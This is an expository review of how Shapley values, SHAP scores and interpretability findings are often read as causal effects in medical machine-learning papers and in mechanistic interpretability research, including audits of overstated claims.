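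Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the explanations of several equally accurate models and distrusting them if they disagree. Disagreement is a useful warning sign, but models can also agree on a feature that isn't a cause. In the diabetes example, every accurate model would give a large breakfast a negative score, although breakfast has no effect on the disease. Explanations also depend on the scoring method. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An author who reads such scores as facts about the world could reach different conclusions by switching methods.

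Medical researchers usually explain their models with SHAP. The review *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research* found it in 63 of 76 publications (83%). This count does not measure how authors interpret SHAP's results.

Health researchers overstated causal claims long before they had such tools. *The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism* (2024) cites a count in which 31% of observational studies from 2006 in four leading obesity and nutrition journals had unjustified causal language in the title or abstract. It also cites a review of the 50 health studies that people shared most on social media in 2015. Reviewers judged the language too strong in 34% of the academic papers and 48% of the news articles about them, so readers who rely on the news may see a stronger claim than the researchers made.

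Three medical papers illustrate how differently authors handle Shapley values, though they cannot show how common each practice is.

In *A model for understanding the causes and consequences of walking impairments*, Schwartz, Steele and colleagues (2022) explicitly present Shapley values as the sizes of causal effects. They base this interpretation on a causal graph with ten groups of variables, such as muscle function and walking mechanics, and they chose the adjustment variables separately for each effect. They then fitted a flexible machine-learning model to 9,504 clinic records and computed the Shapley values from it.

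The causal reading depends on the graph. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the records do not capture a patient's exact medical condition, and that the diagnosis only partly makes up for this. If the condition affects both a muscle and the patient's walk in ways the diagnosis misses, the score for that muscle will be biased. They also write that causal conclusions "are not falsifiable", because nobody can observe the same limb in two states at once. This is too pessimistic about claims of average effects, which a randomized trial can contradict. Records can also count against the graph, since it implies that certain variables are unrelated once others are known.

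In *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, by contrast, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) caution against causal readings of their model, which predicts whether fertility treatment will lead to a live birth. The woman's age and the quality of the embryos had the highest SHAP scores, but they warn in a separate passage on causality that a high score is no evidence that changing a feature would change the chance of a birth. They add that the model's eight features need not be the only causes, or even the main ones. Yet they call these features "established clinical determinants". This is reasonable for age, but the support comes from other fertility research, not from the scores.

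*Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes* (Abegaz and Frietze, 2026) is about patients taking GLP-1 drugs for diabetes or obesity. Abegaz and Frietze state several times that SHAP values do not show causes. Yet their conclusion uses causal language, calling body measurements "central determinants" of weight improvement and the duration of diabetes and other factors "key drivers" of blood-sugar control.

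The patient's body mass index (BMI) at the start had one of the highest scores for weight improvement, and lower values raised the prediction. But Abegaz and Frietze defined improvement as a BMI below 30 at follow-up. A patient who starts at 31 meets that definition by losing about 3% of their weight, while one who starts at 40 has to lose more than 25%. The score may largely reflect this definition. Abegaz and Frietze nevertheless suggest that patients with a lower BMI have a healthier metabolism and so respond better to the drug, though they also mention a meta-analysis of randomized trials in which patients who started with a higher BMI lost more weight.

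Under a different definition, a loss of at least 5% of body weight, the best models' AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.72, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. With either definition, the models can't show who benefits from the drug, because every patient in the data took it.

Abegaz and Frietze's warnings are accurate, but a reader who skips to the conclusion will miss them. In the salary experiment, by contrast, participants saw the warning again before they rated each factor.

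### An average read as an individual effect

Even when a causal graph is right, a score for one patient usually describes an average. Schwartz and colleagues compute Shapley values for individual patients as case studies, and readers can easily take these values as what each problem contributes to that person's walk.

Suppose an inward twist of the thigh bone makes people walk with their toes turned in, and each extra degree of twist adds half a degree of in-toeing on average. The average twist in the records is 30 degrees, and one patient has 50. In a simple additive model, the patient's score for the twist is 0.5 × (50 − 30) = 10 degrees. If the model and the graph are correct, reducing the twist to 30 degrees would reduce in-toeing by an average of 10 degrees among patients with the same recorded features. But an unrecorded trait could make the effect 0.2 degrees per degree of twist for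 half of these patients and 0.8 for the other half. The same correction would then reduce each patient's in-toeing by either 4 or 16 degrees, even though the average is 10.

The fertility scores have a similar limit. Fu and colleagues recommend using such scores in counselling. In their program, the average score for age is slightly above zero at 37, −0.51 at 40 and −2.33 at 45. If treatment fails for a woman of 45, her score can show that age lowered the program's prediction, but not whether the treatment would have worked for her at 37, since that depends on many things missing from the records.

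Joshi and colleagues describe the reverse mistake, inferring a general rule from one case, in research on language models. A saliency map marks the words in a single text to which the model's output was most sensitive, but a paper may present those words as important to the model in general. To support that claim, researchers would have to change the words in many texts and average the effects.

The evidence for both mistakes consists of examples and arguments. None of the counts above measured how often authors confuse averages with individual effects.

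### One circuit and "the" circuit

Any one of nine changes would have raised Tom's predicted salary, so it would be a mistake to read an explanation that gives one of them as showing the only way to raise it. Researchers who study the internals of language models make a similar mistake when they take one circuit for "the" mechanism, which Joshi and colleagues call confusing existence with uniqueness.

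A pilot audit measured how often the wording of interpretability papers goes beyond their evidence. It covered 186 claims from 50 papers, which were not selected at random. Each claim received two grades from 1 to 3, one for the method and one for the wording. Decoding a property from a network's activations got a 1, patching activations got a 2, and testing whether a component is necessary or unique got a 3. The wording grade depended mainly on the verb: 1 for "predicts", 2 for "mediates" and 3 for "encodes" or "computes". The phrase "the circuit" also got a 3.

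Of the 185 claims that had both grades, 99 (53.5%, 95% confidence interval 44% to 63%) were worded more strongly than their method supported. The gap was one grade for 41.1% of the 185 claims, typically because authors described a patching experiment as finding the mechanism. It was two grades for 12.4%, typically because they described decodable information as something the model "encodes". Overstatement was as common outside abstracts as in them, so the limited space in abstracts does not explain it.

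Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, extracted and graded the claims under human oversight. A check of 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections in 16% of them, mostly to the recorded location of the claim. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then graded all the claims independently. Their agreement was 0.66 on the methods and 0.56 on the wording, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The wording score was below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. All seven models agreed on the wording grade for only 34% of the claims.

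The headline figure also depends on how the claims are graded. It falls to 47.0% if gaps that rest only on a definite article or a conventional verb are ignored, so Joshi and colleagues give 47% to 54% as the robust range. But when Opus 4.5 graded the claims again with a fixed prompt, and without the tools and human guidance of the first round, it found a gap in only 41.9%. A fairer summary would be between two fifths and just over half.

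Another problem is that the top grade combines counterfactual claims with claims about uniqueness and meaning. Joshi and colleagues write in the same paper that confusing existence with uniqueness is not a mismatch between levels of causal evidence, yet the audit scores it as one. Their checklist for authors classifies "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, the lowest level, but the audit gives "encodes" the highest grade. Many of the two-grade gaps would disappear if the audit followed the checklist.

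The audit is stronger evidence that readers could overinterpret these papers than that their authors made false claims. It graded "may encode" the same as "encodes" and ignored qualifications elsewhere in a paper. Joshi and colleagues warn against using the audit's result to call the papers' findings unreliable. They point to one paper with overly strong wording whose results several groups have replicated.

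Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined whether authors state the assumptions that would justify a causal claim. One person coded ten papers, chosen to cover different methods, and found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions. Five papers treated a good result on a validation measure, such as the effect of removing a component, as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true. Three did so in part. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, kept validation and causal assumptions separate.

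Lin and Liu also cite a case in which later work undermined an unstated assumption. Researchers had attributed a model's behaviour to individual features found by a sparse autoencoder, as if there were one correct list. Leask and others trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the larger one's features were missing from the smaller one.

For a larger audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.56 on what kind of claim a paper made but only 0.26 on whether it disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu interpret the low figure as a sign that authors state their assumptions unclearly. However, the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, and authors may well have stated them in the main text.
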